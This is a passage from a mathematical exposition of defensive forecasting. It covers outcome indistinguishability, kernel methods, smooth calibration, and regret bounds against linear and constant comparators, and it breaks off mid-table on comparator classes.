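Let $v$ be any fixed list of $d$ weights, and let $f(x, p) = \langle v, \Phi(x, p)\rangle$ be the corresponding combination of features. Such an $f$ is a *test function*. Its total product with the residuals is $\langle v, V_T\rangle$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

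$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, f(x_t, p_t)\right| \le \frac{M\,\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

This holds for all $v$ at once, including one that a critic picks after seeing every outcome. With the three features above and 10,000 rounds, the average product of the residual and the cloud cover is at most 0.017 in absolute value.

If the constant 1 is among the features, the average residual is also small, and so is the covariance of $r_t$ and $f(x_t, p_t)$ over the rounds. In this sense, the residuals are nearly uncorrelated with every test function. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Fairness to Infinity* that even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could not guarantee a total residual smaller than order $\sqrt{T}$. Tests of this kind therefore cannot distinguish the defensive forecasts from the true probabilities.

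Errors may persist if no combination of the features can express them. Suppose the features are only 1 and $x$, and cloud cover takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often. The average residual might be 0.1 on clear days, −0.2 on half-cloudy days and 0.1 on overcast days. Both running sums are then zero, although the forecasts are on average 20 percentage points too high on a third of all days. With a third feature, such as $x^2$, the error would produce a nonzero sum.

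Vovk distinguishes *calibration*, which concerns features that depend only on the forecast, from *resolution*, which concerns features that depend only on the context. Forecasts can pass tests of both and still fail a test that uses the forecast and context together. Suppose the four combinations of forecast (0.3 or 0.7) and weather (clear or cloudy) are equally common. Forecasts of 0.3 are too low by 0.1 on clear days and too high by 0.1 on cloudy days, and for forecasts of 0.7 the errors are reversed. The average residual is zero at each forecast level and in each kind of weather, even though every combination is off by 0.1. Detecting these errors requires features that multiply a function of $x$ by a function of $p$.

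### Outcome indistinguishability

When the running sum is short, certain averages over many rounds are close to what they would be if each outcome were the flip of a coin that lands on 1 with probability $p_t$.

Let $g(x, p, y)$ be any quantity that depends on the context, forecast and outcome, and suppose that the difference the outcome makes is a combination of the features:

$$g(x, p, 1) - g(x, p, 0) = \langle v, \Phi(x, p)\rangle .$$

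Let $\tilde y_t$ be a simulated outcome, equal to 1 with probability $p_t$ and to 0 otherwise. The lemma, in Perdomo and Recht's form, is

$$\frac1T\,\Big|\sum_{t\le T} \big(g(x_t, p_t, y_t) - \mathbb{E}\,g(x_t, p_t, \tilde y_t)\big)\Big| \le \frac{M\,\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

The proof starts from the identity $g(x, p, y) = g(x, p, 0) + y\,\langle v, \Phi(x, p)\rangle$, which holds because $y$ is 0 or 1. The expected value of $g$ for the simulated outcome is $g(x, p, 0) + p\,\langle v, \Phi(x, p)\rangle$. Subtracting cancels $g(x, p, 0)$, so round $t$ contributes $(y_t - p_t)\langle v, \Phi(x_t, p_t)\rangle$. These terms sum to $\langle v, V_T\rangle$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality completes the proof.

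For example, suppose a farmer leaves the share $1 - x$ of the hay outside each morning and loses it if it rains. The loss is $g = (1 - x)\,y$, so rain adds $1 - x$ to the loss, which corresponds to $v = (1, 0, -1)$. An insurer who treats the forecasts as true probabilities expects a loss of $(1 - x_t)\,p_t$ on day $t$. With the three features above, the lemma ensures that the farmer's actual average loss over 10,000 days is within 0.025 of the average the insurer expects.

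The proof does not require random outcomes. They can follow a fixed pattern, or an opponent can choose each one after seeing the forecast. The only randomness is in the simulated coin flips used for comparison. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and the forecast is 0.5 every day. With the features 1 and $p$, both running sums always stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so these tests cannot distinguish a perfectly predictable sequence from coin flips. If we add a feature that is 1 on even days and 0 on odd days, its running sum grows by 0.5 in absolute value every two days, and the defensive forecaster has to move away from 0.5.

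Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues introduced this property in 2021 as *outcome indistinguishability*. They borrowed from cryptography the idea that two sources count as the same if no test in a given class can tell them apart. Their setting had a fixed probability distribution. Dwork, Hays and colleagues moved the property to the game with arbitrary sequences and showed that it is essentially equivalent to small correlations between residuals and test functions. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends it to outcomes with several classes and to vector outcomes. It also gives an efficient way to find the forecasts in those cases, a problem that Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues left open in 2005.

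### Joining feature lists

Two guarantees combine easily. If $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_b$ are feature maps with lengths at most $M_a$ and $M_b$, the forecaster puts one list after the other and runs the same algorithm on the longer list. Squared lengths add, so the new bound is

$$M = \sqrt{M_a^2 + M_b^2} .$$

Every test function of either list is also a test function of the joint list, with zero weights on the other list's features. Both guarantees therefore still hold, with $M$ in place of $M_a$ or $M_b$. If both maps have length 1, each bound increases by about 41 per cent.

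The forecaster can also favour one list. Multiplying every entry of $\Phi_b$ by $c$ changes the joint length to $\sqrt{M_a^2 + c^2M_b^2}$ and divides the weights needed for the tests in $b$ by $c$. If $M_a = M_b = 1$ and $c = 1/2$, the bound is $1.12\sqrt{T}$ for the tests in $a$ and $2.24\sqrt{T}$ for those in $b$, compared with $1.41\sqrt{T}$ for both without the scaling.

The number of features matters only through the length of the feature vectors. Dwork, Hays and colleagues forecast whether two members of a professional network will connect. One of their sets of tests has a feature for every pair of demographic groups. If nobody belongs to more than three groups, at most nine of these features equal 1 for any two people, so $M$ is at most 3 even with hundreds of groups.

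The worst case is a long list of unrelated features that can all be large at once. With $m$ features between −1 and 1, $M$ can be as large as $\sqrt{m}$, or about 32 for 1,000 features. For a finite list of yes-or-no tests with no useful structure, Dwork and colleagues instead recommend an algorithm by Gupta and colleagues. Its error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $m$.

### Kernels and infinitely many features

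The feature vectors enter the algorithm only through inner products. Writing out the running sum in the error function gives

$$S_t(p) = \Big\langle \Phi(x_t, p), \sum_{s<t} r_s\,\Phi(x_s, p_s)\Big\rangle = \sum_{s<t} r_s\, k\big((x_t, p), (x_s, p_s)\big),$$

where the *kernel* $k$ is the inner product of two feature vectors. A forecaster who can compute $k$ directly never needs to write down $\Phi$, which may then have infinitely many entries. This is the general form of Vovk's K29. The kernel measures similarity, so $S_t(p)$ is a total of past residuals that gives the most weight to rounds resembling today's context and the candidate forecast.

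A function $k$ is a kernel if it is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that $\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\lambda_j\,k(z_i, z_j) \ge 0$ for all points $z_i$ and numbers $\lambda_i$. K29 also requires $k$ to be continuous in the forecast. Each kernel has its own space of test functions, called its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. Every function $f$ in this space has a norm $\lVert f\rVert$, and its values are inner products, $f(x, p) = \langle f, \Phi(x, p)\rangle$.

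The induction for the running sum used nothing but inner products, so it carries over unchanged. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to $f$ and the running sum then gives, for every $f$ in the space,

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, f(x_t, p_t)\right| \le \lVert f\rVert\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2\, k\big((x_t, p_t), (x_t, p_t)\big)} \le M\,\lVert f\rVert\sqrt{T},$$

where $M^2$ is now the largest value of $k$ at two identical points. K29\*, the variant that pulls forecasts towards 0.5, halves the last bound. The norm plays the part that $\lVert v\rVert$ played before and acts as a price for complexity, since a test function that varies sharply has a large norm and a weak guarantee.

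Vovk and colleagues derived their first kernel by adding up tests. They placed many narrow bell curves $I_j$ of width $\sigma$ evenly along the interval from 0 to 1, one for each region of forecasts they wanted to check. The sum $\sum_j I_j(p)\,I_j(p')$ is approximately proportional to the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(p - p')^2/4\sigma^2)$, so a single formula replaces thousands of separate accounts.

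Adding kernels joins their feature lists, and multiplying kernels gives products of their features, which the joint tests of calibration and resolution require. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo shows that to use K29 for a given class of tests, it is enough to find a kernel whose space contains them and check that $M$ and the norms are bounded. Vovk proves that with a Gaussian kernel on bounded contexts, the average of $r_t f(x_t, p_t)$ tends to zero for *every* continuous $f$, including those outside the kernel's space, though the result gives no rate for those.

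### Smooth calibration

Strict calibration requires that it rain on 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of exactly 0.3, and likewise for every other forecast. The matching test function is discontinuous, with value 1 at $p = 0.3$ and 0 elsewhere. Kakade and Foster's *smooth calibration* uses continuous test functions instead. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of $|\sum_t r_t f(p_t)|$ over all functions $f$ from $[0, 1]$ to $[0, 1]$ whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

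Vovk's kernel for this purpose comes from the Fermi–Sobolev norm,

$$\lVert f\rVert^2 = \Big(\int_0^1 f(u)\,du\Big)^2 + \int_0^1 f'(u)^2\,du ,$$

and is

$$k(p, p') = \tfrac12\min(p, p')^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-p,\, 1-p')^2 + \tfrac56 .$$

To check that the two belong together, fix $p$ and treat $k$ as a function of $u = p'$. Its integral over $[0, 1]$ is 1. Its slope is $u$ to the left of $p$ and $u - 1$ to the right. The inner product of $f$ and $k$ is therefore

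$$\int_0^1 f(u)\,du + \int_0^p u f'(u)\,du - \int_p^1 (1-u) f'(u)\,du ,$$

and integrating the last two terms by parts turns the whole expression into $f(p)$, as the definition requires.

The kernel is largest when both forecasts are 0 or both are 1, where it equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac56 = \tfrac43$. Any function in the definition of smooth calibration has an integral of at most 1 and a squared slope of at most 1, so its norm is at most $\sqrt2$. K29 therefore keeps the smooth calibration error below

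$$\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac43}\cdot\sqrt{T} = \sqrt{8T/3} \approx 1.63\sqrt{T},$$

and K29\* keeps it below half of that. After 10,000 rounds the two bounds are 163 and 82, or 0.016 and 0.008 per round. (Perdomo and Recht give $\sqrt{2T}$ for K29, which would need a kernel that never exceeds 1.)

The growth rate cannot be improved. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that an opponent can force an expected error of order $\sqrt{T}$ on every forecaster. The best earlier lower bound was of order $T^{1/3}$. Their opponent shifts the chance of rain according to the forecaster's total past residual, which penalizes compensating for old errors.

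Guarantees are weaker for a narrow range of forecasts. Vovk takes a test function that is 1 inside an interval and falls gradually to 0 over a width of $2\epsilon$ at each end. Its squared norm is $1/\epsilon$ plus the squared width of the interval. For forecasts between 0.65 and 0.75, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the K29\* bound after 10,000 rounds is 577. If half of the forecasts fall in that interval, their average residual could still be as large as 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million.

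The norm must grow without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks because of Dawid's opponent, who chooses rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Vovk and colleagues explain that a defensive forecaster facing this opponent makes forecasts closer and closer to 0.5, some just below it and some just above. It always rains after those just below and never after those just above, so the forecasts are badly calibrated in the strict sense. But a continuous test function gives almost the same weight to 0.499 and 0.501, so the residuals of about 0.5 and −0.5 cancel.

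Smooth calibration also shows what joining costs. Perdomo and Recht add the kernel $1 + pp' + \langle x, x'\rangle$, which has the features 1, $p$ and $x$, to the Fermi–Sobolev kernel. If contexts have length at most 1, the sum can reach 13/3 instead of 4/3, so the bound on the smooth calibration error rises from $1.63\sqrt{T}$ to $2.94\sqrt{T}$. (The tutorial states $2\sqrt{T}$.)

### Running time

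With $d$ explicit features, the forecaster stores only the $d$ entries of the running sum, and each bisection step takes about $d$ multiplications. With 1,000 features and 14 steps, a round takes about 14,000 multiplications, and later rounds take hardly more.

With a kernel, the forecaster generally has to store every past context, forecast and residual, and each bisection step in round $t$ takes $t - 1$ kernel evaluations. At 14 steps per round, that is about 700 million evaluations over 10,000 rounds, and 10,000 times as many over a million rounds.

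A kernel can still be faster in a short game. Suppose the context has 100 numbers and the tests are all polynomials in them of degree at most 3. An explicit list has 176,851 features, while the kernel $(1 + \langle x, x'\rangle)^3$ takes about 100 multiplications to evaluate. The kernel is faster for roughly the first 1,800 rounds, and the explicit list is faster after that.

Some kernels let the forecaster compute $S_t(p)$ without summing over every past round. The Fermi–Sobolev kernel is a quadratic function of $p$ on either side of each past forecast, so a forecaster who keeps the past forecasts in a sorted tree, with partial sums of $r_s$, $r_s p_s^2$ and $r_s(1 - p_s)^2$, can compute $S_t(p)$ in about $\log t$ operations. Perdomo and Recht's joint kernel adds terms that need only the explicit running sum of the features 1, $p$ and $x$, so the forecaster can aim for smooth calibration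 and a low Brier score together and still avoid the full sum.

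## From small running sums to small regret

A defensive forecaster with the right features has low regret under the Brier score. The proof needs one line of algebra and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and most of it carries over to other losses.

### The bound for linear comparators

Take any forecast $p$, comparator forecast $q$ and outcome $y$. Writing $y - q$ as $(y-p) + (p-q)$ and squaring gives

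$$(y-q)^2 = (y-p)^2 + 2(y-p)(p-q) + (p-q)^2 .$$

Rearranging,

$$(y-p)^2 - (y-q)^2 = 2(y-p)(q-p) - (p-q)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is what one round adds to the regret. The first term on the right is the residual times the gap between the two forecasts, and the second is never positive. If $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$ and it rains, both sides equal 0.21.

Let the comparator be linear, $q_t = \langle w, x_t\rangle$, with a weight vector $w$ of length at most $W$. This includes rules with an intercept if one entry of $x_t$ is always 1. The forecaster uses the features $\Phi(x, p) = (x, p)$. Contexts have length at most $B$ and forecasts are at most 1, so the squared length of a feature vector is at most $1 + B^2$. The bound follows in five steps.

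1. The gap between the forecasts is a combination of the features: $q_t - p_t = \langle (w, -1),\, \Phi(x_t, p_t)\rangle$.
2. The vector $(w, -1)$ is the same in every round, so it comes out of the sum: $\sum_t r_t (q_t - p_t) = \langle (w, -1),\, V_T\rangle$.
3. Summing the identity over all rounds and dropping the squared gaps shows that the regret against $w$ is at most $2\langle (w, -1),\, V_T\rangle$.
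4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $2\sqrt{1 + W^2}\;\lVert V_T\rVert$.
5. The defensive condition keeps $\lVert V_T\rVert$ below $\sqrt{(1 + B^2)\,T}$.

Together,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T (y_t - p_t)^2 - \sum_{t=1}^T (y_t - \langle w, x_t\rangle)^2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{(1 + W^2)(1 + B^2)\,T} .$$

For $W = B = 1$ the right-hand side is $4\sqrt T$, which is 400 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.04 per round, and falls to 0.004 per round after a million. The guarantee is weak in short games. Up to round 256 it allows an average loss at least 0.25 above the comparator's, so a constant forecast of 0.5 also satisfies it, since that forecast never loses more than 0.25 a round. K29\* halves the bound.

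The same forecaster has the same bound when outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the share of the day during which it rained. The identity holds for any $y$, and $(y - p_t)\,S_t(p_t)$ is linear in $y$, so if it is at most zero for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, it is at most zero in between. Vovk's *On-line regression competitive with reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* proves a version for outcomes in any known interval $[-Y, Y]$ and comparators from a kernel's function space, with the comparator's norm replacing the length of $w$.

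The forecaster never uses $W$, so the bound holds for every $w$ at once, with $\lVert w\rVert$ in place of $W$. Vovk presents this as a main difference from earlier work on online regression, which fixed a limit on the comparator's size in advance.

The bound depends on the units of the context. Suppose $B = 10$ and $W = 0.1$. The comparator's forecasts are still at most 1 in size, but the bound is now $20.2\sqrt T$. Scaling the forecast feature fixes this. If the forecaster uses $(x, 10p)$ instead of $(x, p)$, the vector in step 1 becomes $(w, -0.1)$ and the bound falls to $4\sqrt T$. In general, the best scaling factor is $\sqrt{B/W}$, which gives a bound of $2(1 + WB)\sqrt T$. Choosing this factor requires a guess at $W$.

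### Why the tutorial's constant is larger

For the same linear comparators, Perdomo and Recht prove a regret bound of $2\sqrt{(5 + 4W^2)(2 + B^2)\,T}$. They use the features $(1, p, x)$ and apply the lemma on outcome indistinguishability twice, first to show that the forecaster's loss is close to what it would be if each outcome were a coin flip with probability $p_t$, and then to show the same for the comparator's loss. They add the two errors. The table shows how much each difference from the direct proof increases the bound when $W = B = 1$.

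| Proof | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| Direct proof, features $(x, p)$ | $4.00\sqrt T$ |
| Direct proof, features $(1, p, x)$ | $4.90\sqrt T$ |
| Separate bounds for the forecaster and the comparator | $7.75\sqrt T$ |
| Both bounds rounded up to one common expression | $10.39\sqrt T$ |

The lemma needs the constant feature because rain changes the Brier loss of a forecast $p$ by $1 - 2p$. The direct proof uses only the difference between two such terms, $(1 - 2p) - (1 - 2q) = 2(q - p)$, so the ones cancel. The separate bounds also assume that the running sum points in the worst direction for both the forecaster's loss and the comparator's loss. These directions differ, so the sum can't point fully in both at once.

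The second row of the table applies to the tutorial's forecasts unchanged, so they have a better guarantee than the tutorial's theorem gives. Vovk's regression theorem also bounds two sums separately. It has the factor $\lVert w\rVert + 1$ where the direct proof has $\sqrt{1 + \lVert w\rVert^2}$, which makes the factor at most 41 per cent larger.

### What each feature does

The regret against $w$ has three parts:

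$$2\sum_t r_t\, q_t \;-\; 2\sum_t r_t\, p_t \;-\; \sum_t (p_t - q_t)^2 .$$

The context features control the first sum. When every entry of $\sum_t r_t x_t$ is small, no linear rule with moderate weights can gain much by, for example, forecasting a higher chance of rain on cloudy days. Noarov and Roth call this condition *multiaccuracy*.

The forecast feature controls the second sum. If $\sum_t r_t p_t$ is very negative, the forecaster could have done better by shrinking its forecasts towards 0. Noarov and Roth call the condition that this sum is small *self-orthogonality*, which is much weaker than calibration.

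In ordinary least-squares regression, the second condition holds automatically. The residuals are uncorrelated with each explanatory variable, and the fitted values are a fixed combination of those variables, so the residuals are also uncorrelated with the fitted values. An online forecaster's rule changes from round to round, so its forecasts are not a fixed combination of this kind.

### The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …

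Without the forecast feature, regret can grow steadily. A forecaster who has only the constant feature, starts at 0 and breaks ties towards 0 repeats the previous outcome, as before, so alternating outcomes make every forecast wrong. The loss is 1 per round, against 1/4 for a constant forecast of 1/2, so the regret grows by 0.75 per round and reaches 7.5 after ten rounds.

The running sum of the residuals looks perfect because it only alternates between 1 and 0. But the forecaster isn't tracking $\sum_t r_t p_t$, which falls by 1 every two rounds. On wet days $p_t = 0$, so the product is 0. On dry days $p_t = 1$ and $r_t = -1$, so the product is $-1$.

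With the features $(1, p)$, the error function is $S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} r_s + p\sum_{s<t} r_s p_s$. In the first round it is zero everywhere, and the forecaster starts at 1/2.

| Round | $S_t(p)$ | Forecast | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.25p | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 3 | −0.5 − 0.75p | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.5 − 0.75p | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | −0.167 − 1.194p | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
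| 6 | 0.833 − 1.194p | 0.698 | 0 | 0.487 |
| 7 | 0.136 − 1.681p | 0.081 | 1 | 0.845 |
| 8 | 1.055 − 1.607p | 0.656 | 0 | 0.431 |
| 9 | 0.398 − 2.038p | 0.196 | 1 | 0.647 |
| 10 | 1.203 − 1.881p | 0.640 | 0 | 0.409 |

The second coefficient becomes negative in round 3 because the forecast of 1 in round 2 was wrong. From then on, the coefficient lowers high forecasts. Without it, the forecast in round 4 would have been 1 again instead of 0.667.

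The total loss is 6.51. The constant 1/2 loses 2.5, so the regret is 4.01. To compute the bound, write the gap $1/2 - p$ as $\langle v, (1, p)\rangle$ with $v = (1/2, -1)$, which has length $\sqrt{1.25} = 1.118$. The squared length of the running sum is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} r_t^2\,(1 + p_t^2) = 6.514 + 1.880 = 8.394 ,$$

so the regret is at most $2 \times 1.118 \times \sqrt{8.394} = 6.48$. The worst-case formula, which replaces every residual and every forecast by 1, gives $2\sqrt{1.25 \times 2 \times 10} = 10$.

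Over a longer game the forecasts approach 1/2, and the first of these bounds becomes almost exact. Each forecast is then a root of $S_t$, so the running sum is perpendicular to $(1, p_t)$. Since $p_t$ is near 1/2, this makes the sum nearly parallel to $v$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is almost an equality. The regret grows like $1.25\sqrt T$, or roughly 0.0125 per round after 10,000 rounds.

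### When a comparator forecasts well

The worst-case bound counts every residual as 1. If the forecaster does well, the residuals are small, and so are the steps of the running sum. Let $L$ be the forecaster's total loss and $L^*$ the comparator's. The squared step in round $t$ is at most $(1 + B^2)\,r_t^2$, so

$$\lVert V_T\rVert \le \sqrt{(1 + B^2)\,L} .$$

The loss $L$ has taken the place of $T$. With $c^2 = (1 + W^2)(1 + B^2)$, the same proof as before gives

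$$L - L^* \le 2c\sqrt L .$$

The unknown $L$ is now on both sides. Adding $c^2$ to both and completing the square gives $(\sqrt L - c)^2 \le L^* + c^2$. Therefore $\sqrt L \le c + \sqrt{L^* + c^2}$, and squaring gives

$$L \le L^* + 2c^2 + 2c\sqrt{L^* + c^2} .$$

If some comparator is perfect, then $L^* = 0$ and the forecaster's total loss stays below $4c^2$, however long the game lasts. For $W = B = 1$ that limit is 16, the loss from sixteen completely wrong forecasts. The next table gives the regret bound after 10,000 rounds for the same $W$ and $B$, for which the worst-case formula gives 400.

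| Comparator's total loss | Comparator's average loss | Bound on the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 135 |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 208 |

Vovk proved a bound of this kind for kernels in the regression paper by solving the same quadratic inequality. Noarov and Roth have a similar result for weighted combinations of simple rules. If some combination is perfect, their forecaster's average loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

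### The argument in reverse

Conversely, if a running sum is large, a simple correction to the forecasts would have reduced the loss. Suppose $f$ is a test function with values between −1 and 1, and $R = \sum_t r_t f(x_t, p_t)$ is far from zero. Adding $\beta f$ to every forecast would have changed the total squared loss by $-2\beta R + \beta^2 \sum_t f(x_t, p_t)^2$. The best choice of $\beta$ would have lowered the loss by $R^2/\sum_t f(x_t, p_t)^2$, which is at least $R^2/T$. For example, if the average product of residual and test function is 0.1, this correction would have lowered the average loss per round by at least 0.01.

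*Calibration via Regression* (Foster and Kakade, 2006) builds a forecasting method on this observation. The method starts from online ridge regression, which refits a linear rule to all past rounds before each forecast, with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression already has low regret against linear rules, but its forecasts can be badly biased. In the paper's example, the only context is the constant 1, and the outcomes are 0 for the first half of the game and 1 for the second half. Regression essentially forecasts the average of past outcomes. Its total loss is about $T/4$, the same as the best constant forecast's, yet its residuals add up to about $0.35\,T$. So low regret alone doesn't make the running sums short.

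Foster and Kakade repair the bias by adding the forecast itself to the list of explanatory variables. The forecast then appears on both sides of the regression equation, and the forecaster has to solve for it. If $\theta_0$ is the weight on the forecast and the other features are the entries of $x_t$, the solution is

$$p_t = \frac{\sum_i \theta_i x_{t,i}}{1 - \theta_0}$$

when this lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise an endpoint. For general test functions that are continuous in the forecast, they prove that a solution always exists, by much the same crossing argument as in the three-step search.

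Low regret against this larger class implies low regret against every rule of the form "the forecast plus $\beta$ times a feature". By the calculation above, no feature can then correlate strongly with the residuals. For $d$ test functions with values between 0 and 1, each sum $\sum_t r_t f_i$ stays below $2\sqrt{(T+1)(d+1)\ln(T+1)}$ in absolute value. Foster and Kakade thus derive small correlations from low regret, the reverse of defensive forecasting. Both derivations require the forecast to be one of the features.

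### Other losses

The Brier identity is a special case of an identity that holds for any loss. Let $\ell(a, y)$ be the loss of an *action* $a$, which may be a forecast or some other decision. Let $\Delta(a) = \ell(a, 1) - \ell(a, 0)$ be the amount by which rain changes that loss. Vovk called this the action's *exposure* in the 2005 paper on convex losses. As in the proof of the indistinguishability lemma, the actual loss minus the loss expected under a chance of rain $p$ is $(y - p)\,\Delta(a)$.

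Write $\pi(p)$ for the action with the smallest expected loss under $p$. For a proper loss, this is $p$ itself. Applying the formula for the excess loss to $\pi(p)$ and to a comparator's action $q$, and subtracting, gives

$$\ell(\pi(p), y) - \ell(q, y) = (y - p)\,\big[\Delta(\pi(p)) - \Delta(q)\big] - d(p, q) .$$

Here $d(p, q)$ is the expected loss of $q$ under $p$ minus that of $\pi(p)$. It is never negative because $\pi(p)$ is the best action under $p$. The proof uses properness only here, and this step is valid even though no true probability exists. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) call $d$ the properness gain in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*. Most proofs drop this term, as step 3 did above.

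The loss doesn't have to be a score for forecasts. For example, suppose an umbrella seller orders a quantity $a$ each morning at a cost of $a^2$, and sells all of it for 1 per unit if it rains. The loss is $a^2 - a\,y$, and the best order is $p/2$ when the probability of rain is $p$.

| Loss | $\Delta(a)$ | Test function $\Delta(\pi(p)) - \Delta(q)$ | Properness gain $d(p, q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
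| Brier score | $1 - 2a$ | $2(q - p)$ | $(p - q)^2$ |
| Log loss | $\ln\frac{1-a}{a}$ | $\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$ |
| Umbrella order | $-a$ | $q - p/2$ | $(q - p/2)^2$ |

To get a regret bound, the forecaster includes $\Delta(\pi(p))$ as a feature, along with enough context features to express $\Delta(q(x))$ for every comparator. The same five steps then apply.

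For the log loss, the comparators that suit the context features are the rules whose log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, are linear in $x$. These are the rules of logistic regression. The new difficulty is that the feature $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Vovk handles it with K29\*, whose bound on the running sum multiplies each squared feature length by $p(1-p)$. The product $p(1-p)\big(\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\big)^2$ never exceeds 0.44, so the regret is at most

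$$\sqrt{(1 + W^2)\,(0.44 + B^2/4)\,T} ,$$

or $1.17\sqrt T$ for $W = B = 1$. K29\* also never forecasts exactly 0 or 1 here. Near the ends of the interval, the term that pulls towards 0.5 contains the square of the log-odds and outweighs the running sum, which contributes only a multiple of the log-odds.

The absolute loss causes a different problem, because the best action jumps from 0 to 1 at $p = 1/2$. Vovk's theorem still covers this case because every action between 0 and 1 has the same expected loss when the forecast is exactly 1/2, so the action can move continuously from 0 to 1 while the forecast stays at 1/2. If only the actions 0 and 1 are available, this isn't possible, and the forecaster has to randomise.

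### Competing with the best constant action

Perdomo and Recht work out the simplest general case, in which the comparators are constant actions. Let $b$ be the largest value of $|\Delta(a)|$ over all actions. They use two features,

$$\Phi(x, p) = \big(\Delta(\pi(p)),\; b\big) ,$$

whose length is at most $b\sqrt2$. The forecaster plays $a_t = \pi(p_t)$, and the proof compares four totals.

1. The actual loss of the actions $a_t$ is within $b\sqrt{2T}$ of the loss one would expect if the forecasts were true probabilities. This is the indistinguishability lemma with the weights $(1, 0)$.
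2. That expected loss is no larger than the expected loss of any constant action $a$, because $\pi(p_t)$ is the best response to $p_t$ in every round.
3. The expected loss of $a$ is within $b\sqrt{2T}$ of its actual loss. This is the lemma again, with the weights $(0, \Delta(a)/b)$, whose length is at most 1.

The regret is therefore at most $2b\sqrt{2T}$. For the umbrella seller no sensible order exceeds 1/2, so $b = 1/2$, and after 10,000 days the seller is at most about 141 behind the best fixed order. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality once, to the difference of the two weight vectors, improves the bound to $2b\sqrt T$, or 100 for the seller.

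The proof needs only that $b$ is finite and that $\Delta(\pi(p))$ is continuous in $p$, so the loss doesn't have to be convex in the action. Perdomo and Recht take this line of argument from recent work on forecasting for many losses, and they credit Foster and Kakade with a much earlier link between small correlations and low regret under squared loss.

### Replacing the running sum by another learner

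The running sum is one of several possible choices of weight vector. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes the method as a game in which a learner picks a weight vector $\theta_t$ each round and receives reward $r_t\,\langle \theta_t, \Phi(x_t, p_t)\rangle$. The forecaster sees $\theta_t$ and chooses $p_t$ so that this reward is at most zero for either outcome. If the learner has low regret, the total reward of any fixed weight vector $v$, which is $\langle v, V_T\rangle$, can't be much larger than the learner's total. Since the learner's total is at most zero, $\langle v, V_T\rangle$ is at most the learner's regret.

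Follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard algorithm that picks the best weights so far with a penalty on their size, chooses a positive multiple of the running sum. That multiple doesn't affect the forecaster's search for a root, so the forecasts are the same as K29's. The textbook regret bound for this learner is twice the bound from the induction.

Other learners give other guarantees. Noarov and Roth use one learner for a class of simple rules, a second that tracks only $\sum_t r_t p_t$, and a third that weights the first two. Farina and Perdomo also use learners that tolerate delays, so a doctor who forecasts a diagnosis today but learns the answer only at a follow-up visit can still correct for past errors as the answers arrive.

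### Where the proof uses each premise

| Premise | Step that uses it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The features are continuous in $p$ | The search for a forecast | $S_t$ can jump over zero, and Dawid's opponent then gains in every round |
| Feature vectors have length at most $M$ | The bound $\lVert V_T\rVert \le M\sqrt T$ | If the contexts grow like $\sqrt t$, the bound grows like $T$ |
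| The comparator's weights have length at most $W$ | The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | Weights of length $\sqrt T$ make the bound grow like $T$ |
| The comparator's weights stay fixed | Taking $(w, -1)$ out of the sum | Weights that change freely can match every outcome |
| The forecaster's action is the best one under $p_t$ | Dropping the properness gain | The dropped term can add to the regret in every round |

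The limits $M$ and $W$ affect only the size of the bound. A forecaster can run the basic algorithm without knowing $M$, $W$ or the horizon $T$, because none of them appears in the error function.

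## The comparator class

The regret proof depends on writing the gap between a comparator's forecast and the forecaster's as a fixed linear combination of the features, $q(x) - p = \langle v, \Phi(x, p)\rangle$. It gives no guarantee against a rule for which no such $v$ exists. For example, when wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster with the features $(1, p)$ settles near 0.5 and has a loss of about 0.25 a round. If the sky at dawn were overcast ($x = 1$) before every wet day and clear ($x = 0$) before every dry one, the rule $q(x) = x$ would have zero loss. The regret against it would then grow like $T/4$ over $T$ rounds. The forecaster needs $x$ among its features to compete with that rule.

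### From a class to its features

Every class requires the forecast $p$ as a feature, together with enough functions of the context to build each comparator. The arithmetic is simplest if all forecasts are measured from 1/2. Write a comparator as $q(x) = \tfrac12 + \langle w, z(x)\rangle$, where $z(x)$ is a list of context features of length at most $B$ and the weights $w$ have length at most $W$. The forecaster uses $\Phi(x, p) = \big(z(x),\, c\,(p - \tfrac12)\big)$. The vector in the proof is then $v = (w, -1/c)$, and the best scaling factor, $c^2 = 2B/W$, gives

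$$\text{Regret}_T \le (1 + 2WB)\sqrt T .$$

| Comparator class | Context features $z(x)$ | $W$ | $B$ | Regret bound |
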